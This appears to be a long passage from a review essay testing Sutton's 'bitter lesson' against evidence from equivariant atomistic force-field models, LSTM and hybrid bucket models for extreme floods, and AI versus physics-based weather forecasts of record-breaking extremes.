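In one experiment, every network was trained with the same amount of computation, but the amount of distinct data varied by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the equivariant transformer performed far better than the standard one. Augmentation closed this gap when training went through the same data thousands of times, with new random transformations each time. When there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer still performed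 better.

Both networks still had some built-in structure. They ignored the order of their inputs and moved each object as a rigid body, a constraint that had substantially improved accuracy in early trials. The experiment therefore shows that augmentation can replace one kind of structure when other kinds remain in place.

Results for image classification are similar. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) cites a finding that large models with enough augmentation match equivariant ones at classifying spherical images, although the augmented models learn the symmetry only approximately.

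### Accuracy with the same computation

Brehmer and colleagues also varied the training computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, with practically unlimited data. The equivariant transformer's error was about half the standard one's at every budget. For C operations, the best achievable errors were

1.03/C^0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

By these formulas, the ratio between the errors falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and the curves would meet at about 10²⁷ operations. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the ratio may not be falling.

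Comparing the models by operation count instead of training time also favours the equivariant transformer, because its many small steps use the hardware less efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same operation count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. If the equivariant transformer took ten times as long, the standard one could do ten times as much training in the same time, which would cut its error by a factor of 10^0.268, or 1.85, and remove nearly all of the equivariant transformer's lead.

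More recent comparisons use models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Chemists and materials scientists use these models in place of much slower quantum calculations, which supply the training data. Kreiman and colleagues compared their transformer with a small version of eSEN, a leading equivariant model. They trained both on the same 4 million structures with about the same number of operations, and tested them on molecules with compositions absent from the training data.

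| | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 6 million |
| Energy error (meV) | 118.0 | 129.8 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time per prediction, 100 atoms (ms) | 17.2 | 26.3 |
| Atoms processed per second in training | 42,000 | 32,000 |

The transformer was faster and predicted energies slightly more accurately, but its force errors were 41% larger, which matters because most applications depend mainly on forces.

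Bigi and colleagues had stronger results with PET, which has no built-in rotational symmetry but is restricted to nearby atoms. On a benchmark for finding stable crystals, PET's F1 score, which reflects both missed crystals and false alarms, was 0.924, compared with 0.925 for eSEN and 0.906 for NequIP, another equivariant model. PET had the lowest error in predicting how crystals conduct heat, at 0.119, compared with 0.170 for eSEN and 0.125 for NequIP. On a set of molecules, its energy errors were lower than eSEN's in all seven categories, and its force errors were lower in five.

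PET made three times as many passes through the molecular data as eSEN, which fits the idea that it had to learn the symmetry first. Bigi and colleagues think the total computation was about the same because each of PET's passes took less, but they inferred this from the models' prediction speeds, as nobody had published eSEN's training time. The crystal results also come from averaging over a grid of rotations, although this made a significant difference only to the predicted atomic positions.

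### Does the advantage of symmetry grow?

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) challenge Sutton most directly. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, they conclude that symmetry matters more as training grows. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules, using each molecule once, and measured how fast the error fell as computation increased. The error is proportional to 1/C^γ, where C is the amount of computation, so a larger γ means faster improvement.

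| Network | How it represents geometry | γ | Error left after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.403 | 40% |

The pattern was similar when measured by training time instead of operations. Augmenting the data with rotated copies did not change this pattern. In a test with 100 passes over 1% of the data, augmentation stopped the unconstrained network from overfitting, but the network's γ stayed at about 0.14 and eSEN's lead kept growing. Averaging predictions over rotations lowered the error by a constant factor and left γ unchanged.

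These results support using elaborate geometric features more than they support symmetry itself. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, yet γ rises from 0.173 to 0.403 across them. Moving from a network without symmetry to the simplest symmetric one raises γ by only 0.031. Raising the order of the tensors within eSEN also increased γ.

The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found ordinary transformers unstable at larger sizes, so they used a network that passes messages between atoms instead. If their formulas held at the budget of Kreiman and colleagues, an unconstrained network's error would be about 25 times eSEN's, but Kreiman's transformer had 1.4 times eSEN's force error and a lower energy error. The two studies differ in their data, error measures and size of eSEN, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such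 a large gap. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) also supports learning the structure from data. It tests adding geometric features to an attention-based model at several model and data sizes, and concludes that networks can learn such structure as they grow.

Advocates of symmetry have meanwhile made equivariant models faster. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, made NequIP five to ten times faster to train, mainly through better software. Their largest version, which has 32 million parameters compared with PET's 730 million, matches the overall benchmark score of a large eSEN model and makes predictions about ten times as fast.

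This weakens the claim that unconstrained models are faster. Bigi and colleagues found PET an excellent compromise between speed and accuracy on molecules, but the models they timed included eSEN and not NequIP. They acknowledge that further software work could change the comparison in either direction. Sutton assumes that built-in structure makes computation harder to use. Whether this is true for rotations now seems to depend largely on how much effort engineers have put into the software.

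### Long simulations

Small errors can build up in long simulations of atoms, as they do in climate models. A 100-picosecond run with half-femtosecond steps uses a model's forces 200,000 times, so even a slight bias towards one direction can matter. Bigi and colleagues recommend randomly rotating the structure at every step, which prevents the build-up and adds almost no computation.

Energy conservation is harder to achieve without building it in. A network can guarantee it by predicting the energy and calculating the forces from its slope, like the networks that model rubber and living tissue. Predicting the forces directly is two to three times faster but doesn't guarantee conservation. Suppose the predicted forces include a slight swirl, 0.01·(−y, x). An atom that travels once round a circle of radius 1 gains 0.01 × 2π, or about 0.063 units of energy, and about 63 units after a thousand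 laps.

Bigi and colleagues know of no simple way to teach energy conservation through data augmentation. They found that models that predict forces directly often did worse in applications than energy-conserving models, even when their test errors were as low or lower. They therefore recommend direct forces mainly for early training or for simulations that regularly switch to energy-conserving forces.

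Kreiman and colleagues had similar results. With direct forces, the energy drifted noticeably in their simulations. After further training with forces calculated from the energy, the transformer conserved energy in simulations of five molecules, though this training was less stable. In a separate test at constant temperature, the direct-force transformer reproduced the distances between atoms better than two small eSEN models did. The reference distances came from a larger learned model, so they may differ from those in nature.

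Approximate symmetry can also change the outcome of a calculation. In one arrangement of titanium atoms, all the forces cancel by symmetry, although the arrangement is unstable at low temperature. An equivariant model leaves the atoms there indefinitely. PET's small asymmetries move them into a more stable arrangement. This is arguably more realistic, but it can cause problems for software that identifies crystals by their symmetry. Across about 257,000 crystals, PET with energy-conserving forces kept the original symmetry in 70% of cases by a strict standard and 88% by a looser one.

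### What rotated copies cannot teach

Data augmentation can replace built-in symmetry only because the designer already knows the symmetry. Someone who rotates a molecule also knows how to rotate its forces, so the correct forces for each copy follow from the original ones. The designer still assumes the symmetry, but puts it in the training data instead of the architecture.

Learning in Sutton's sense would mean finding structure that nobody supplied. Kreiman and colleagues have some evidence of this from a transformer with no built-in rule that nearby atoms matter most. In its early layers, attention fell steeply with distance and became weak beyond 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers of other models set a fixed cutoff. Later layers attended more to distant atoms, especially for isolated atoms.

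Rotated copies also have to cover every orientation that will matter. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that augmentation over all rotations closed the accuracy gap but never made the symmetry exact. It also notes that when the copies cover only a narrow range of angles, nothing in an ordinary network's architecture extends the symmetry to the rest. An equivariant network handles orientations it hasn't seen exactly as it handles those it has.

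The claim about broad data has similar limits. Pretraining on many materials helps. Bigi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained PET model on a smaller, more varied dataset, and its error was half that of a model trained only on that dataset. But the extra data must contain the right kind of variety. Kavanagh and colleagues enlarged their training set from 10.5 million to 113 million structures and saw little improvement in finding stable materials. Most of the added structures were distorted versions of compounds already in the set, which added no new chemistry. The additions did improve predictions of heat conduction, which depend on how atoms behave when displaced.

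Broad data can help in the same way with rivers and weather, because an event with no precedent in one place may have happened in another. It does not help with conditions that have never occurred anywhere. A designer can add 4 K to the temperatures in a stored weather record, but no rule as simple as a rotation gives the resulting convection. The correct answers have to come from simulations, such as the detailed cloud simulations that Beucler and colleagues used, or from an assumption, for example that convection depends on relative humidity in the same way in the original and warmer climates. Wehenkel and colleagues could train on simulated pendulums outside their data only because they had the equation for gravity.

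Sutton's examples from games don't have this problem. A Go program can learn from positions that no human has ever reached, because the rules of Go simulate the game perfectly. Any simulator of a river or the atmosphere is a model that may be wrong in new conditions, and measurements from familiar conditions cannot fully establish whether it is.

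## Whether a water balance helps predict unprecedented floods

Hydrologists have decades of measurements from hundreds of rivers, so they can compare physical and learned models by training them on ordinary years and testing them on the largest floods. Purely learned models are the most accurate overall, but critics doubt that they are reliable for floods larger than any in their training data. These critics want to keep a water balance in the model, which requires all rain and snow to evaporate, stay in the ground or run off.

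Hydrologists often give a river's flow as a depth, by dividing the volume of water by the area that drains into the river (its basin). A flow of 1 mm a day from a basin of 100 km² is 100,000 m³ of water a day. Rainfall has the same unit, so the two are easy to compare. The usual measure of accuracy is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the measured flows and their average).

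It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average flow. Hydrologists often describe the size of a flood by its return period. In any given year, a river has a 20% chance of reaching its five-year flood and a 1% chance of reaching its 100-year flood.

### Why an LSTM has a ceiling

The standard learned model is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads the weather one day at a time, typically for the past 365 days, and keeps a memory made up of numbers called cell states. Each day it updates every cell state c and calculates a hidden value h from it:

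cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ
hₜ = oₜ·tanh(cₜ).

The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o are sigmoids, so they lie between 0 and 1. The new information g is a tanh, so it lies between −1 and 1. All four depend on the day's weather and the previous day's hidden values. The forget gate can preserve a cell state for months, so the state can behave like a store of snow or groundwater. But it has no physical unit and need not conserve anything.

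The last layer, or head, turns K hidden values into a flow:

Q = b + w₁h₁ + … + w_K·h_K.

Every hidden value lies between −1 and 1, so no term can be larger than the absolute value of its weight. Therefore

Q < b + |w₁| + … + |w_K|,

however hard it rains. With a bias of 3 mm a day and weights of 30, −20 and 10, for example, the ceiling is 63 mm a day. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) derived this limit in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*. Unlike the bounded outputs described earlier, it doesn't come from anything the designer knows about the river. It depends on the weights that training happens to produce, although anyone who has the weights can calculate it before relying on the model.

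### HBV and the flood hybrid

HBV, a widely used Swedish model, represents a basin as a set of buckets for snow, soil water and groundwater. The soil bucket passes on a share of the incoming water equal to

(soil water / soil capacity)^β,

where β is a parameter that the user fits to the river. If the soil is half full, it passes on 50% of the water when β = 1 and 12.5% when β = 3. The groundwater buckets below release a fixed fraction of their contents each day, so twice as much water in a bucket gives twice the outflow. HBV has no ceiling, because the buckets have no maximum outflow and the water has to go somewhere.

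In most of these studies, the hybrid is an LSTM that sets the parameters of 16 HBV models. It outputs 210 values, 13 for each HBV model and two for a final step that spreads the water's arrival over several days. In each HBV model, 11 parameters stay fixed and two, including β, can change from day to day. The predicted flow is the average outflow of the 16 models after the final step. Training adjusts the LSTM to bring this flow closer to the measured flow, and the LSTM can change the prediction only through these parameters.

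### Training without the largest floods

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) started the current dispute with *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. They trained models of 498 US basins on years in which the river stayed at or below its five-year flood, then tested them on years with larger floods. The models were an ordinary LSTM, a mass-conserving LSTM and the Sacramento model, another bucket model. They also included the US National Water Model, a more detailed physical simulation, for reference.

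In the mass-conserving LSTM, each cell state is an amount of water in millimetres. Each day the network divides the rain among the cells in shares that add up to 1, moves water between cells without changing the total, and releases a fraction of each cell's contents. Suppose 100 mm falls on two empty cells, which receive 70 and 30 mm and release 50% and 10%. The outflow is 35 + 3 = 38 mm, and 62 mm stays in the cells. With 300 mm of rain and the same fractions, the outflow is 114 mm, so the outflow has no fixed upper limit. The network leaves one cell's outflow out of the river flow it predicts, to allow for evaporation and other losses.

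The table gives medians across the basins, as first published.

| | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento | National Water Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, all years from 1996 to 2014 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency, years with large floods | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Bias in the highest 2% of flows, years with large floods | −17% | −24% | −31% | −20% |

Both networks beat the Sacramento model in the large-flood years, which contradicted the common view that learned models fail on extremes. But the water balance seemed to make the LSTM worse in those years, when Frame and colleagues had expected it to help. They had reasoned that an ordinary LSTM could discard the water from an unfamiliar storm, while the mass-conserving one would have to store or release it.

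They explain that a constraint can only remove functions from the set a network could learn, so it helps only if it makes a good function easier to find in training. This argument is sound for fitting the training data. But many functions can fit those data equally well and still differ on floods larger than any in the data. A true constraint can rule out some of the bad ones, even if training already works perfectly.

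Inaccurate rainfall data may be a better explanation. If gauges regularly record 100 mm when 130 mm falls, an ordinary LSTM can correct for the undercount, while a mass-conserving one can use only the recorded 100 mm and whatever water it has stored. But inaccurate rainfall doesn't explain why the Sacramento model did worse than the mass-conserving LSTM, since both have to account for the same recorded water. Frame and colleagues attribute that gap to the Sacramento model's equations.

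In *Corrigendum to “Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events”*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) report that the study's code started each year on 10 January instead of 1 October, which divided the training and test data wrongly. After the correction, both LSTMs still beat the Sacramento model on every measure, but all three models lost accuracy at a similar rate as floods became rarer. The National Water Model did best on floods with return periods above 25 years, but the comparison is unfair to the other models because its developers had tuned it on years within the test period without leaving out the large floods. The correction replaces the graphs but not the medians in the table, so the size of the mass-conserving LSTM's disadvantage is uncertain.

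### Errors near 60% with and without buckets

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) used a similar test in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* to compare an LSTM, the hybrid and HBV. They divided 34 years of data from each of 531 US basins, using that basin's five-year flood as the threshold. This gave 9,489 years for training and 3,429 for testing, and they discarded the years in between so that no test data leaked into training. They trained the LSTM and the hybrid on all the basins together but fitted a separate HBV model to each basin.

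Over the whole test period, the median efficiency was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. The LSTM was also slightly better on peaks with return periods of up to 25 years. For rarer peaks, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equally accurate, and which did better depended on the random seed used in training. On floods with return periods above 50 years, all three models had typical errors close to 60%. The models underestimated the most extreme floods, so when a river reached 100 mm a day, a typical prediction was about 40 mm.

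The LSTM's ceiling was 83.9 mm a day, and its highest prediction was 78.9. A few basins had floods of 200 to 400 mm a day. For a flood of 300 mm a day, the LSTM's error would be at least 72% because of the ceiling. The ceiling's effect was clearest in a group of wet basins in the Pacific Northwest, where the hybrid did better than the LSTM on floods above the 100-year level. In seven of the ten basins with the largest errors there, the flood was higher than the LSTM could predict.

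Most of the test floods were below the ceiling. A flow of 40 mm a day may be unprecedented for a river in a dry region but fairly ordinary for one in a wet region, and the LSTM was trained on rivers of both kinds. The test mixes floods that are new to one river with floods that are new to the whole dataset. The LSTM's good results come mostly from the first kind, which fits the argument for training on broad data. The ceiling matters for the second kind.

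The hybrid had no such ceiling, so something else must explain its failures. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues examined four of the largest floods. In two of them, the recorded rain was enough to produce the flood, but the hybrid predicted far too little. HBV has no direct route from rain to river, so all the water passes through buckets that release it gradually. Suppose 200 mm of rain enters a bucket that releases 30% of its water a day. The outflow is 60 mm on the first day, 42 mm on the second and 29 mm on the third. If the real basin sheds 150 mm on the first day, the model's prediction for that day is 60% too low, even though the model loses no water. The same weakness probably explains why the LSTM did better than the hybrid in the dry centre of the country, where rain from short, intense storms runs straight off the surface.

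The LSTM inside the hybrid could in principle have made the buckets respond faster by changing β. But although the hybrid's flow is unbounded, its parameters can vary only within ranges that the designers chose in advance, and β reached the limit of its range in the most intense storms.

In the other two floods, more water ran off than the gauges had recorded as rain. Either the rainfall figures were too low, or snow that fell weeks earlier had melted and HBV's simple snow equation failed to reproduce the melt. If the rainfall figures were too low, the water balance itself prevented a correct prediction.

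Chaopeng Shen, whose group developed the original version of this hybrid, also disputed its quality during the paper's public review, objecting that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had rebuilt it in different software and trained it differently. They defend their version as appropriate and correct in *Response to CC1*, and the published paper shows that it matched the original on an earlier benchmark, though that benchmark did not test unseen extremes. Song, Sawadekar and colleagues, including Shen and Frame, found in *Improving Physics-informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* that a similar hybrid did beat the LSTM on unseen extreme floods. The two groups therefore disagree about both the result and the reason for it.

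### A ceiling below the training data

All these tests keep large floods out of the training data, which no forecaster would do. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) left the floods in and trained an LSTM and the hybrid on ten years of data from Swiss rivers. The largest flow in the training data was 183 mm a day, from a mountain stream in August 2005, but the LSTM could predict at most 73 mm a day.

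On ordinary test data, the LSTM did better than the hybrid, with a median efficiency of 0.84 compared with 0.79 and smaller errors at the peaks. Baste and colleagues then took 201 days of heavy rain in 25 catchments and replaced the rain with the amounts engineers use to design dams and drains, for return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years.

The LSTM never predicted more than 60 mm a day, even when the researchers gave it 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, which is far more than Switzerland could ever receive. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm. The LSTM's predicted peak rose by only 6%, and the hybrid's by 51%. The share of rain that runs off therefore shrank in the LSTM's predictions, whereas hydrologists generally expect it to grow in larger storms, or at least not to shrink, because more of the ground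 is already saturated.

The highest prediction is lower than the ceiling because predictions reach the ceiling only if every hidden value is at the extreme that raises the prediction most. In the example with weights of 30, −20 and 10, the second hidden value would have to be near −1 while the others are near 1. If heavy rain pushes all three towards 1, the prediction approaches 3 + 30 − 20 + 10 = 23 mm a day, below the ceiling of 63.

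The gates impose a further limit in a one-day storm. Since i and g cannot exceed 1, one day's weather can add at most 1 to a cell state. If the cell state was zero the day before, tanh(c) can reach only 0.76, however much rain falls. Baste and colleagues count a unit as saturated when the absolute value of tanh(c) reaches 0.9, which requires a cell state of about 1.5 in absolute value. In one catchment, no more than 32 of the 64 units were saturated after a one-day storm, but up to 52 after a three-day storm.

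The gates also stop responding as the rain gets heavier, because each one approaches 0 or 1. If an input gate has learned weights that close it in heavy rain, little of that rain reaches the cell state. Baste and colleagues found that in most of their one-day storms, either the input gate kept the extra rain out of the cell states or the forget gate discarded most of what they already held. So replacing the final tanh would not be enough to solve the problem.

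Training could have raised the ceiling above 73 mm a day by making the weights larger. But only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01% of the total, had flows above that level, and fitting them might have made predictions for ordinary days less accurate. Baste and colleagues gave the largest errors more weight in training, but this helped only partly. Replacing the final tanh with softplus, which has no upper limit, made training unstable.

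These experiments show that the LSTM responds implausibly to extreme rain, but they can't confirm the hybrid's predictions, because nobody has measured the floods that such storms would cause. The hybrid's response was close to proportional to the rainfall, which may be too weak if a larger share of the rain runs off in heavier storms. Its highest prediction was 144 mm a day, which was also below the largest flood in its training data.

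### The value of many basins

Kratzert and colleagues recommend training a network on many rivers rather than one. A single river's record contains few large floods, but a network trained on hundreds of rivers can learn from the floods in all of them, using each basin's climate, soil and terrain to identify similar basins. Frame and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an LSTM predicted flow in rivers absent from its training data better than conceptual models calibrated on those rivers. This is strong evidence for learning from broad data, since a conceptual model fitted to one river cannot draw on the others.

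Training on more rivers or using a larger network also raises the highest flow the LSTM can predict. Baste and colleagues trained further networks on Swiss and US basins together. All flows are in millimetres a day.

| Hidden units | Training basins | Largest flow in training | Ceiling | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
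| 256 | Swiss and US | 299 | 193 | 110 |

With both changes, the highest prediction nearly doubled, from 60 to 110, which is a real improvement for a Swiss river. But the US data also included larger floods, and 110 is only 37% of the largest flow in the combined data, while the original network's 60 was 33% of the largest flow in the original data. The bigger networks' response to increasing rain still flattened, so more data of the same kind makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it.

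### Testing the response to extra rain

A good efficiency score is weak evidence that a model conserves water. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *HydroTuring* with two simple bucket models fitted to the same artificial river. One conserved water and had an efficiency of 0.97, while the other lost 15% of its water to a hidden leak and still scored 0.93.

They therefore built 37 tests of whether a model conserves mass, energy and momentum, and ran them on 32 models. One was an LSTM from the line of models behind a global flood-forecasting system. It could not be scored on 26 of the tests. Most of these require figures for evaporation, stored water or heat, but the LSTM predicts only river flow, so nobody can check whether it balances its water. The missing scores do not count as failures. On the 11 tests that needed only river flow, it passed five and failed six.

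The most relevant failure came when Li and colleagues enlarged the biggest storm in a simulated record by up to ten times. Of 526 mm of added rain, the LSTM predicted that 35 mm, or 7%, would reach the river. The soil in the simulated basin could hold at most 320 mm, so much of the excess should have run off. A simple bucket model that conserves water exactly predicted that between 56% and 100% of the added rain would reach the river. In another test, adding a storm reduced the LSTM's predicted flow on a later day.

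A hybrid model containing HBV passed the extreme-rain probe but failed six others. For example, when the same precipitation fell as rain instead of snow, its total runoff changed by about 35% of the rain, while the probe's limit was 5%. Li and colleagues also tested a mass-conserving network at five stages of its training. At every stage, it accounted for its water to within 0.001% of the rainfall, yet it failed between two and six other probes. A water balance constrains how much water there is but not when it reaches the river, and at four of the stages a wet basin produced barely more runoff than a dry one from the same storm, or even less.

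The probes may be somewhat unfair to the LSTM. The basin and its weather were artificial, and the researchers had to fill in several inputs with derived or average values. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always tell a violation of physics from a network's trouble with unfamiliar inputs. This distinction matters less for extreme floods, because predicting them means handling unfamiliar inputs. But the 7% figure comes from one released network in an artificial basin. It agrees with Baste and colleagues' experiments but adds no evidence from measured floods.

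### Hourly floods across the United States

*Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, by Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), is strongest in its evidence from measured floods. Its hybrid model divides the country into small areas, each with its own HBV model, and routes the water through more than 800,000 connected stretches of river. Neural networks set the parameters throughout. At 2,831 gauges, the hybrid's median hourly efficiency was 0.683, compared with 0.461 for version 3.0 of the National Water Model.

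To compare the hybrid with learned models, Yang and colleagues retrained it on a standard set of smaller basins. An hourly LSTM had a slightly higher median efficiency than the hybrid, 0.726 against 0.710. But on floods above the 100-year level, the hybrid's median error in peak height was about 39%, which is 34% lower than the LSTM's 59.4%. The hybrid's median timing error was also smaller, at 3 hours compared with 5.5.

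This is the best result so far for a hybrid on rare floods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the water balance. The hybrid and the LSTM used different weather data, which could matter a great deal for the heaviest storms, and only the hybrid divided each basin into parts. Because the training period was a continuous run of years, some of the rare floods may also have resembled floods in the training data.

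Comparing versions of the hybrid is more informative because they used the same weather data. Yang and colleagues added a faster release of water from saturated ground and a direct route to the river for rain that falls faster than the ground can absorb it. The median efficiency rose only from 0.706 to 0.710, but the errors at flood peaks fell for every return period, most for sharp floods in small, dry basins. This supports Acuña Espinoza and colleagues' suspicion that their hybrid fell short partly because it lacked a fast route. Both versions conserved water, so the improvement came from a better description of how the water moves.

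### How much the network should control

If the buckets do the extrapolating, there is a case for a simpler hybrid in which the network controls less. Baste and colleagues found that the output of the LSTM inside their hybrid also levels off in extreme storms. The parameters it sets for the buckets then hardly change as rain increases, so the hybrid's response is nearly proportional to the rain, as the buckets' own response is. Parameters that vary from day to day may therefore add little in the storms that matter most. In ordinary weather, they give the LSTM more room to compensate for faults in the buckets, a risk that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also point out. A model with fixed parameters and a fast route for water to reach the river would have to produce floods through the right process.

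The direct evidence, however, is against a simpler hybrid. *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* (2026), the published version of Song and colleagues' study, reports that letting more parameters vary improved predictions of extremes and did not worsen predictions in basins outside the training data. Song and colleagues hypothesize that the hybrid underestimates peaks less than the LSTM does because of the hybrid's water balance and the way its buckets exchange water. The case for a simpler hybrid is plausible but needs a test in which the simple version also has the fast route.

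### A comparison that could settle the dispute

The existing studies change too many things at once. An LSTM and a hybrid differ in whether they have a ceiling, conserve water or contain buckets, and often in their weather data and software too. A decisive comparison would use the same weather data, basins and training years for every model, and would include versions that differ only in the ceiling, only in water conservation or only in the buckets.

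One useful comparison is a hybrid that can multiply the recorded rain by a learned factor, which Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest as a remedy for faulty gauges. It keeps the buckets but no longer has to balance the recorded water. Another is an LSTM that predicts flow as a multiple of recent rainfall plus a constant, so its ceiling rises with the rainfall even though it has neither buckets nor a water balance. If this LSTM matched the hybrid on the largest floods, the hybrid's advantage would come from having no fixed ceiling. If the hybrid with adjustable rain did best, the advantage would come from the buckets, and a strict balance would be a handicap. There would be good evidence for the water balance itself only if the strict hybrid beat both.

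The test should also include some floods that exceed anything in their own river's training record and others that exceed every flow in the training data from any river. Only the second kind tests how the models perform beyond the range of all their training data. Such floods are rare. Frame and colleagues' test data contained just 84 cases above the 100-year level, and these may not all be independent because neighbouring basins often flood in the same storm. The comparison would therefore need records from many countries, several training runs of each model, and the original hybrid software alongside the rebuilt version. It would also need floods with reliable rainfall data from radar or dense gauge networks. Otherwise, a model that does not enforce the water balance could score better by correcting errors in the rainfall measurements.

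## Whether AI weather models fail on record-breaking extremes

The LSTM's equations cap the river flow it can predict. For the much larger networks that now forecast the world's weather, the evidence for a limit comes from comparing forecasts with observations. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion and heating of the air, which still hold when the weather breaks records. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, usually without explicit physics. Critics argue that this gives them a structural limit near the most extreme values in that history. Defenders reply that the critics' tests would make even a perfect forecast look limited.

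### Errors that grow with the margin

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argued that AI models are limited in their ability to forecast records. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017. Any value beyond these in 2020 counted as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell and time counted separately, so one heatwave could contribute many records.

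The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four give a single forecast instead of probabilities. Over all days, the AI models mostly had lower errors. For record-breaking events, HRES had lower errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The results were similar for 2018, and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for operational use.

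The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The errors came mainly from bias, with forecasts too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. The AI models also forecast too few records. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI forecasts have an implicit cap around the most extreme value in training, while HRES can extrapolate because it uses physical principles. They expect similar trouble from AI models that forecast probabilities, because those models are trained on the same data.

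Judging forecasts only on days that turned out extreme can reward a model that predicts extremes too often. The study therefore also compared HRES and the operational GraphCast on cases where both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had lower errors, though on far fewer cases. This comparison leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast.

### What selection does to a perfect forecast

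Suppose the temperature's departure from normal is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A model trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average outcome, which is the predictable part alone. This forecast is unbiased over all days. But a departure of 4 usually requires both parts to be high, and because they vary equally, each contributes 2 on average, so the ideal forecast falls short by an average of 2. When the departure is 6, the average shortfall is 3. The shortfall therefore grows linearly with the margin by which a record is broken, even though the forecast has no upper limit.

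*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that an ideal forecast of the average is too low among outcomes above a threshold. For any given forecast situation, raising the threshold either increases the shortfall or leaves it unchanged.

Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can also favor a model that exaggerates. Suppose a second model forecasts twice the predictable part. On days when the departure is 4, it has no bias and a typical error of 1.4, compared with 2.1 for the ideal forecast. Over all days, its mean squared error is twice that of the ideal forecast.

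The growing errors are therefore not evidence of a cap, but they don't explain why HRES did better. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) attribute HRES's advantage to its being a single simulation of the weather, which does not shrink towards the average. In the example, this isn't enough to explain the advantage. A single run adds its own random part to the predictable part. If that random part is unrelated to the real unpredictable part, the run also averages 2 on days when the departure is 4, and its typical error is 2.3, slightly larger than the ideal forecast's.

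HRES must therefore have predicted something that the AI models missed, exaggerated the extremes, or benefited from the way it was scored. Wessel and colleagues found that for heat records, HRES forecasts were warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble more than 80% of the time. A random member of an ideal ensemble would be warmer than the average only about half the time. HRES had a finer grid than the ensemble, which may account for part of the difference.

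The selection argument also does not fit well with how the gap varies with lead time. At short lead times, most of the weather is predictable. If the predictable part has variance 1.9 and the unpredictable part 0.1, the ideal forecast misses a departure of 4 by only 0.2. Selection should therefore have the least effect at short lead times, but Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap there.

### Two estimates of the same weather

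Part of the gap comes from the reference data. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast. Both datasets estimate the actual weather, but HRES-fc0 comes from a newer version of ECMWF's model with a grid of about 9 km, compared with 31 km for ERA5. They often differ on whether a record was broken. When Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited 2020 on a coarser grid, ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records, and only 2,548 of them were also records in HRES-fc0.

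The table gives their typical (root-mean-square) errors two days ahead, on records identified in ERA5. Each column uses the same forecasts and events but a different reference.

| | Heat (K), against ERA5 | Heat (K), against HRES-fc0 | Wind (m/s), against ERA5 | Wind (m/s), against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
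| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

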